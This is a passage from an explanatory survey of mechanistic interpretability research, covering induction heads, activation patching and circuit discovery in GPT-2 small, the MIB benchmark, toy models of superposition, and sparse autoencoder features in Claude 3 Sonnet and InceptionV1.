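The strongest evidence came from removing heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit of context came from induction heads. In small models with MLP blocks, removing induction heads clearly reduced the benefit, but the researchers considered the evidence only suggestive that these heads supplied most of it. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, which would have taken much more compute. For those models, the evidence consisted of correlations,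 similarities to the small models and striking examples, such as a head in a 40-layer model that copied repeated random tokens and also attended to matching words across English, French and German.

Later experiments filled part of this gap and showed that the results depend heavily on the measure used. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated in a prompt. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on prompts containing ten worked examples. Heads that score highly as one kind also tend to score highly as the other, so when they removed one kind, they kept the top 2% of the other. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing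 function-vector heads lowered it severely.

On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the order reversed in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. A result in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this. The damage from removing induction heads grew with position in the text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads levelled off. On a synthetic task in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

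The mechanism has held up well, and induction heads do matter in larger models. But the claim that they account for most in-context learning has not held up if the term means learning a task from examples, as it now usually does. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started training as induction heads, so the simpler mechanism may help models learn the more complex one.

### Why MLP blocks stopped the programme

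MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and path expansion can't pass through them. It does reach the entrance. In a one-layer model, the total arriving at the neurons, before the nonlinear function, is

W_I W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_I W_OV^h W_E) t_j

where W_I holds the neurons' input weights. This has the same form as the formula for the logits, so one can read which words excite a neuron and through which head. On the other side, W_U and the output weights give the neurons' direct effect on the logits, but the nonlinear function in between prevents a researcher from multiplying the two sides together. In a deeper model, the output of one MLP block feeds another, and the need to name neurons returns.

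Neurons still seemed the right place to look, because their nonlinear function gives them a privileged basis. Rotating the vector (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), and a linear layer can undo the rotation. With a ReLU in between, however, the rotation changes the result. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), while it leaves (1.41, 0) unchanged, and rotating that back gives (1, −1). Attention patterns and tokens also have a privileged basis, but queries, keys, values and the residual stream do not.

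This reasoning from the architecture is useful but can be wrong in both directions. Work that the Transformer Circuits Thread lists for March 2023 found that individual coordinates of the residual stream are special in practice, and provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. A privileged basis also makes it only plausible, not certain, that features line up with neurons. Many neurons in language models were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks let features overlap so that they can store more features than they have neurons.

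### Building a model with clearer neurons

One way round the problem was to change the model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

in which each neuron's value is multiplied by its share of the softmax. A strong activation in one neuron survives, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0). Activity spread over several neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The network thus has a reason to give a feature its own neuron.

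To test the result, some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which was which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, usually looking at about 20 passages that strongly activated it, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. At 64 layers the difference was smaller, 42% compared with 33%, perhaps because the neurons in the largest model represented ideas that took longer to recognise.

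The new neurons were useful. In a one-layer model, one neuron fired on base64, a way of encoding data as jumbled letters and digits. Its output weights promoted fragments of mixed-case text and suppressed common English words. The neuron's top examples and weights supported the same description, though they could easily have supported different ones. Early layers in larger models contained separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

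SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales the whole vector, after the SoLU. But rescaling can restore the spread-out activity that SoLU had suppressed. Features that don't line up with neurons could therefore survive as small, easily overlooked activations and become large again before the next layer uses them.

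In the SoLU study, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, far more of the weak activations had nothing to do with either word. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the difference was large. The study's main test could not have detected it, because it used only strong activations. The researchers later became more pessimistic about that test after finding that a neuron with one clear meaning at high activation may have several at lower levels. Research on curve detectors two years earlier had avoided this problem by sampling every level of activation.

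### What carried over, and what people still teach

Researchers kept reading weights when they moved from images to language, but they now used words instead of pictures to label what each weight connected. They also kept multiplying matrices to skip over an awkward intermediate stage. In InceptionV1 this had meant ignoring a nonlinear function, which sometimes gave misleading results, but the residual stream has no nonlinear function in the way. Researchers also continued to look for recurring motifs. Previous-token heads that feed induction heads appear in many models, much as the same pattern of weights recurred, rotated, across the curve detectors. Attention heads connect one place in the input to another, as the grid of weights over image positions did in image models.

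Much of the 2021 algebra is still in textbooks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers the three kinds of composition and presents the induction head as the prototypical circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses induction heads as a case study in its chapters on features, circuits and training, and gives the logit lens its own section alongside newer variants.

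Finding an induction head, by contrast, is now automated. Using the library TransformerLens, Yin and Steinhardt fed each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, then averaged the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. The score takes no skill to compute, but it covers only half of Olsson and colleagues' definition because it measures where a head attends, not what it copies. It also can't distinguish K-composition from the position-based method in GPT-2. Telling them apart still requires reading the weights or intervening on the model.

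*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) took weight reading further. It reports that for some first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small, the softmax denominator stays nearly constant within one kind of text. Measuring that denominator on a single sample let the researchers treat the heads' combined output as a linear summary of the surrounding words. From the weights and that one sample, they found hundreds of neurons that respond to the general character of a passage, including some that never activated on the sample.

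## 2022 to 2023: testing causes by patching whole models

Patching works on models with MLP blocks, which had stopped weight reading, because it runs the model instead of multiplying its matrices. But the result holds only for the prompts, replacement values and measure that the researcher chose.

### Three runs on one pair of prompts

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a model recall where the Eiffel Tower is. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The procedure takes three runs:

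1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the value saved from the clean run.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component matters for this fact. The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and researchers usually rescale the effect of the patch as

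(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

For instance, if the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, patching the component restores 6/8, or 75%, of the behaviour. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every other component.

Researchers can also patch corrupted activations into the clean run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the two directions as complementary. They can give different results: if two heads do the same job, restoring either one may bring back "Paris", but corrupting only one may change nothing because the other still works.

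### What to put in a component's place

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known patching study. It examines how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. The team measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size means the correct name is about 35 times as likely as the repeated one.

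To find out which heads the model needed, Wang and colleagues removed some of them, a method called ablation. The simplest way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero. But later layers may depend on the head's usual output, so zeroing it can cause damage unrelated to the task, and the team found the results noisy.

They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over many sentences. This removes what varies between the sentences but keeps what they share. One name appears twice in every sentence of the original set, so an average over that set would have kept the information that a name was repeated, which the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar constant.

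Resample ablation replaces the head's value with its value on another real input, as in the Colosseum example. Its supporters argue that substituting zeros or averages can put a network into states that no input would produce. A single resampled value can be unrepresentative, so researchers usually average the results over several.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They introduced path patching, which changes only one component's direct effect on another, leaving out effects that pass through other heads. Three "name mover" heads had a strong direct effect in favour of the correct name. These heads attended mostly to that name and seemed to copy it. To test for copying, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's copying matrix and then by the final matrix, as Elhage and colleagues had done in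 2021. For the name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring words in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

They then looked for what made the name movers attend to the right name. Four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 changed the name movers' queries so that they attended less to the repeated name. These four heads depended on heads that detect repetition, including induction heads. In this case, the induction heads mostly passed later heads the position where the repeated name had first appeared, and did not predict the next word.

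The full circuit had 26 heads in seven groups. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model. However, the researchers lacked time for the weight analysis that would have confirmed what the repetition detectors do, and they left the MLP blocks out of the circuit. Removing any one block after the first barely affected performance, but removing all of them made the task impossible.

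### Faithful, complete and minimal

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the researchers replace everything outside circuit C with its mean, and let M be the whole model. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests:

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) should be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's 3.56.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model should remain similar when one removes the same heads K from both, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K.
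- **Minimality:** every head should matter once one has removed some suitable set of others. Each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

The second test is needed because a model may contain two copies of a mechanism. A circuit that includes only one copy would be perfectly faithful, but removing that copy from both the circuit and the model would leave the circuit empty while the model still worked.

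The researchers couldn't try every K. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst case found sets with differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the behaviour itself, so the circuit was not complete. They also tested a smaller circuit that left out, among others, the heads that lower the correct name's logit. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, but it did clearly worse on completeness when they removed random sets. Judging by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the less complete circuit.

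They also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on repetition, repeating the correct name too should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence that repeated the other name had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but the prediction could have failed.

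### Handing the search to software

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided this kind of study into three steps in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure. They then decide how finely to divide the network. Finally, they run patching experiments to remove the parts the behaviour doesn't depend on. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step.

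ACDC works on the connections, or edges, between components. Starting at the output, it replaces what passes along an edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. It deletes the edge for good if

D(model, circuit without the edge) − D(model, circuit) < τ

where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and τ is a threshold that the user sets. It then does the same for the edges into each remaining component. One test used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they included all five types of component in it.

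ACDC still needs a new run of the model for each edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. For an edge with activation e and a measure L, the estimated effect is

(e_corrupted − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e

This assumes that L changes along a straight line. Suppose an activation must move 4 units, and near its clean value the logit difference falls by 0.5 per unit. The estimate is a fall of 2, even if the curve soon flattens and the true fall is 1.

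Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the results of attribution patching and ACDC with circuits that people had found by hand. Attribution patching matched these circuits better on two of three tasks, but its scores were inaccurate. On one task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. A ranking can be good enough to find the important edges even when the scores are poor estimates. Syed and colleagues suggested using attribution patching first and then running ACDC on what remained.

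The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard. Conmy and colleagues think they probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. The circuit for indirect objects has 1,041 edges, and the number of heads reported for it varies, with 28 instead of 26 in the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild*.

The software could also fail because of choices made before it ran. ACDC missed the heads that lower the correct name's logit unless the user set a very low threshold. On two tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, it did badly when it replaced activations with resampled ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, which had seemed the least defensible choice in GPT-2. Attribution patching can't use ACDC's default measure, KL divergence, because it is at its minimum when the model is unchanged, so every gradient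 there is zero.

### How the contrast and the measure change the answer

Zhang and Nanda repeated earlier studies with different methods, including different ways to corrupt a prompt. Researchers can add random noise to the vectors of the key words or swap in similar words, as with the Colosseum. Kevin Meng and colleagues had used noise in 2022 to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it mostly disappeared when they swapped words.

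Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they found some support in the indirect object circuit. In normal sentences, the name movers give the correct name 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, the same pattern appears with the names reversed, but after noise the heads divide their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after a swap but only 49% of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't dismiss all results based on noise. On some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise did.

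Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring layers at once, which made the peak stronger. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring layers together produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The difference may be real, since layers can work together, but it doesn't show that any one layer in the group stores the fact.

The results also depend on which words are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name, most methods missed two or all three of the name movers, but almost every method found all three when they changed the two names at the start of the sentence. The first change traces information about which name the model should choose, and the second traces where the model processes the names themselves.

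Probability turned out to be a risky measure. After a swap, the correct name has a probability of only about 0.03, so a head that works against that name can lower its probability by at most 0.03. Measuring probability therefore missed one such head, which showed up clearly in the logit difference. The logit difference is also unaffected by heads that raise the logits of all names equally. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the logit difference, and swapping words wherever a suitable swap exists.

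GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% because they only checked which of two names scored higher. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the paper's own prompts.

### Other parts compensate for damage

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit. They guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

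Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. On factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the damage was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers may also depend on the missing output.

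In the examples McGrath and colleagues examined, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. The name "Hydra effect" comes from the monster that grows new heads. They acknowledge that the name is an exaggeration, since the compensation is usually partial.

A small effect after ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, because other components can compensate for its loss. Direct logit attribution, an older method that measures what each component adds to the logits, became a useful check because it shows a component's contribution before any compensation occurs.

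### A patch can work through an unused route

Patching can also give false positives. A whole head or MLP block may carry several features, so researchers began to patch single directions within a component. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction by optimising it until swapping the activation along it changes the output as intended. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

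h_patched = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

where h comes from the current input and h′ from the other one.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem using a network with three hidden units. For input x, the units h₁, h₂ and h₃ have values x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so it always equals x. The information passes through the third unit, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always zero.

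Patching from input 5 into input 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third unit, changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the patch works perfectly. The first unit differs between the inputs, and the patch carries this difference over to the second unit, which the network never uses but which can affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Patching the whole block did not reduce the logit difference. Patching along one direction that DAS had learned in the same block reduced it by 46.7%. Without the part of that direction that can't affect the block's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. MLP blocks are especially prone to this problem because at least three quarters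 of the dimensions in this block's hidden layer have no effect on its output.

A learned direction in the residual stream did work. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. After the same removal, it still reduced the difference by 127.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, objected to calling this an illusion. They argued that the test would also reject directions everyone considers genuine, such as the third unit in the small network. The part of that direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 along it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

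But this calculation leaves the shortened direction with a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the network has only one output and the relevant parts of both directions therefore lie along the same line, (0, 2, 1). This small network illustrates how the problem arises, but we can't use it to show that the test detects the problem.

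Wu and colleagues also questioned the GPT-2 result because the direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They saw this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a component that consistently moves the logit difference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

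Both sides accept that such directions are common, and much of the dispute is over what to call them. In practice, a successful patch shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the model normally uses it. Here, the researchers had reason to be suspicious because an earlier study had mapped the circuit by hand.

### What the benchmark measures

By 2025 there were enough automated methods for finding circuits that researchers needed a common test. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared them on four tasks and four main models. It defines faithfulness as the share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers, where 0 means none and 1 matches the full model. Since a method can find circuits of any size, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.

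It then calculates two scores, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims. One rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other, shown in the table below, is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. This second score also penalises a circuit that does better than the model by leaving out the parts that work against the answer.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
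|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over five steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The version that averages gradients at several points between the two inputs did best overall. The averaging partly corrects for the straight-line assumption. Exact patching often did worse than the approximations, and on a model that the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, it did worse than random scores. It was so slow that they had to use fewer examples. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

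A second part of the benchmark tested methods for finding a variable inside a model, such as the position of the right answer in a list. DAS did best overall, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activations. DAS had an advantage because it learns its directions by optimising the same measure the benchmark uses for scoring.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) calls attribution patching a standard step in circuit discovery. Known causes of error include effects that cancel out and a bias from the softmax in attention. One proposed correction measures a few effects exactly and uses them to adjust the rest. Researchers have also sought better approximations, including the RelP method in the cabinet study. The approach has spread beyond text, and *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) uses patching and a similar faithfulness score on models that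 process audio.

The benchmark supplies the prompts, the contrasts and the measure, so it ranks methods only on how well they search for the circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that the contrast largely defines the task. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit is for preferring the right name to a random name, which differs from producing the right name. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a newer toolkit for discovering, evaluating and applying circuits, still leaves the contrast to the user, who must express a behaviour as a pair of clean and corrupted inputs.

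Researchers studying a new behaviour have to work out their own contrasts, which existing tasks already provide. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Anchoring isn't defined by a single right and wrong answer, so the researchers had to construct a measure and check that it tracked anchoring in the model's answers before they could run the automated search.

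## 2022 to 2024: sparse dictionaries

Patching can test a component or direction only after a researcher has chosen it, so researchers needed another way to find candidates. In an MLP block the obvious candidates were neurons, but many of them seemed to represent several things at once. Researchers hoped to get better candidates from sparse dictionaries learned from the activations. The case for these dictionaries began with an argument that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis.

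### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made the argument with very small networks. Each network takes a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training reduces the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

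When a network has five features to represent and only two hidden numbers, how many it represents depends on how often the features are active. If they are always active, the network represents only the two most important ones, at right angles, much as principal component analysis would. But if all five are equally important and each is active only 5% of the time, the network represents all five, with directions that form a regular pentagon.

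Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also produces a signal at each neighbour, at cos 72° = 0.31 of its own strength. The signal at the other two features is negative, so the ReLU removes it. A negative bias can remove the signal at the neighbours. If each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and each bias is −0.447, the active feature comes out as 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 and its neighbours as 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, so the network recovers all five values exactly.

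This way of storing extra features fails when two features are active together. Two neighbours both come out as 1.45 instead of 1. Two features that aren't neighbours cancel each other and come out as 0, while the inactive feature between them comes out as 0.45. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs, so these errors have little effect overall. If each is active 50% of the time, that rises to 81%. Storing extra features is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse. It also depends on the ReLU, because a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

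Suppose one feature points along the axis of the first hidden number, and someone examines only that number. Three of the five features push it up and two push it down, so it appears to respond to unrelated things, even though each feature has its own clear direction. If neurons in language models are like this, even someone skilled at reading top examples won't be able to describe a single neuron cleanly.

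These networks show that superposition can happen, but not how much occurs in a language model. Elhage and colleagues built the data from sparse features and said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. In 2026 some researchers challenged the idea that superposition makes neurons a poor unit of analysis.

Another option was to train models with cleaner neurons, as the SoLU researchers had tried. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why Anthropic gave this up. A model might have one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens,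 and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training will favour the neuron with two meanings even though nothing is in superposition, so a polysemantic neuron is not, by itself, evidence of superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the model as it is and looks for feature directions in its activations. It has an encoder, which calculates how active each dictionary feature is, and a decoder, which adds the features' directions back together. For an activation vector x, Bricken and colleagues used

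f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where W_e holds the encoder's weights, b_e and b_d are biases, fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction, a vector of length 1. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, rewards low total activation, which usually means few active features. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two.

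Consider a layer with two neurons and three features. One feature sets the neurons to (5, 0), another to (0, 5) and the third to (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can describe the activation (3, 4) perfectly in two ways, as 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. With λ = 0.1, the first description has a loss of 0.7 and the second a loss of 0.5, so training favours the single feature. An encoder that finds it, with b_d set to zero, could look like this:

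| Dictionary feature | Encoder weights | Bias | Value for (3, 4) before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −3/4) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−4/3, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | −20 | 5 |

The same encoder turns (5, 0) into feature 1 alone and (0, 5) into feature 2 alone.

In the same example, the loss is lower if the encoder outputs 4.95 instead of 5, because the reconstruction error rises by only 0.0025 while the penalty falls by 0.005. Training therefore makes the value of every active feature slightly too small, a problem known as shrinkage.

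The loss used to train a sparse dictionary doesn't measure how its features affect the model's output. The dictionary could find patterns in the training text that the model never uses, so researchers have to check those effects separately. The check is fair because the dictionary wasn't trained to fit them.

### Judging features in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP block, about the simplest language model that the 2021 method of reading weights couldn't handle. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 features.

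One feature in the dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. The researchers could calculate these figures because a program can recognise Arabic characters. They chose other features, such as those for Hebrew and DNA sequences, for the same reason, so these cases show that clean features exist but not that they are typical.

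The rest of the analysis drew on older skills. The researchers weighted each activation level by its size, as in the curve study, to see how much the weak, less specific activations mattered. They used path expansion to find which tokens the feature promotes, mostly pieces of Arabic characters. In interventions, subtracting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at its highest value made the model generate text that matched the label.

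A person studying neurons would almost certainly have missed this feature, because only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. When the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random start, its dictionary contained a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original feature's.

One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The SoLU study had looked only at strong activations, so for a fairer sample the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, giving points for confidence in his explanation and for how well it fitted the activations and the tokens the unit promoted. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis.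 The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

The only rater was a member of the team and might have recognised neurons from the look of their examples, which weakens the result. The researchers also left out 460 features that never or almost never fired. But the gap between features and neurons is very large, and features also did better in an automated test. Claude, Anthropic's language model, had to use a description of each unit to pick out the tokens it promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

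Replacing the block's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the block's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading 79% as the share of the block they understood. Some features may have had other meanings when weakly active, and each additional percentage point probably requires many more features than the last.

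Larger dictionaries also split features. The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, the encoding that had its own neuron in the SoLU model, and the 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third had no obvious pattern, but the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and found that it fired on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Someone who didn't decode the string could easily have dismissed the feature as a duplicate.

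### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

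| Dictionary size | Features that never fired on 10 million tokens | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

Some features were very general. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code or to discussions of deception.

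Nobody can write a program that recognises every discussion of neuroscience, as one can for Arabic letters, so the researchers tested specificity with another model, Claude 3 Opus. It rated how well about 1,000 activating passages matched each feature's description, and the researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. Passages that strongly activated a feature nearly always matched its description. However, the researchers had picked these features for their simple interpretations, and the bridge feature also activated more weakly on other monuments and tourist attractions.

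*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* praises the work but objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature", because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. Researchers studying curve detectors had met the same problem in 2020, when they found that weak activations vastly outnumbered strong ones. The name still describes the feature's high activations, which usually affect the output most, but it is misleading for anyone who wants to use the feature as an alarm that goes off at any activation.

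### The curve detectors that neurons had missed

Researchers can check a dictionary more strictly on a network they already understand. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained dictionaries on the five early layers that the image researchers had studied. The method had no information about curves, so it could have failed to find the known curve detectors. That failure would have counted against either the dictionaries or the older work.

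The sparse dictionary found features that closely matched the known detectors, as well as new detectors for orientations that fell between the known ones. Gorton checked the features with the tests from 2020, and also sampled photographs from ten levels of activation instead of relying on those that activated a feature most. The dictionary confirmed and extended the old finding, but only because the old tests were still available and easy to repeat.

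Gorton also examined neuron 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The dictionary split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the dictionary and trained two more dictionaries with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the features a researcher finds depend partly on the penalty they choose.

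Gorton calls the paper a very early report, and it gives examples instead of a systematic count. InceptionV1 has parallel branches, and to save computing time Gorton trained on only one branch per layer in mixed3a and mixed3b, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. But later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, although curve detectors are among the most concentrated. The curve result therefore still holds, but the dictionaries must have missed other features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studied the branches with a newer kind of dictionary.

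Gorton used Lucent, a version of the Lucid library for a newer programming framework. Gorton compared its copy of InceptionV1 with the original and reported in a footnote that small differences in one type of layer had significantly changed the network's behaviour. This also matters to anyone restarting old work, because someone who simply installed the library would have studied a slightly different network from the one in the 2020 papers without seeing an error message.

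### Training a dictionary

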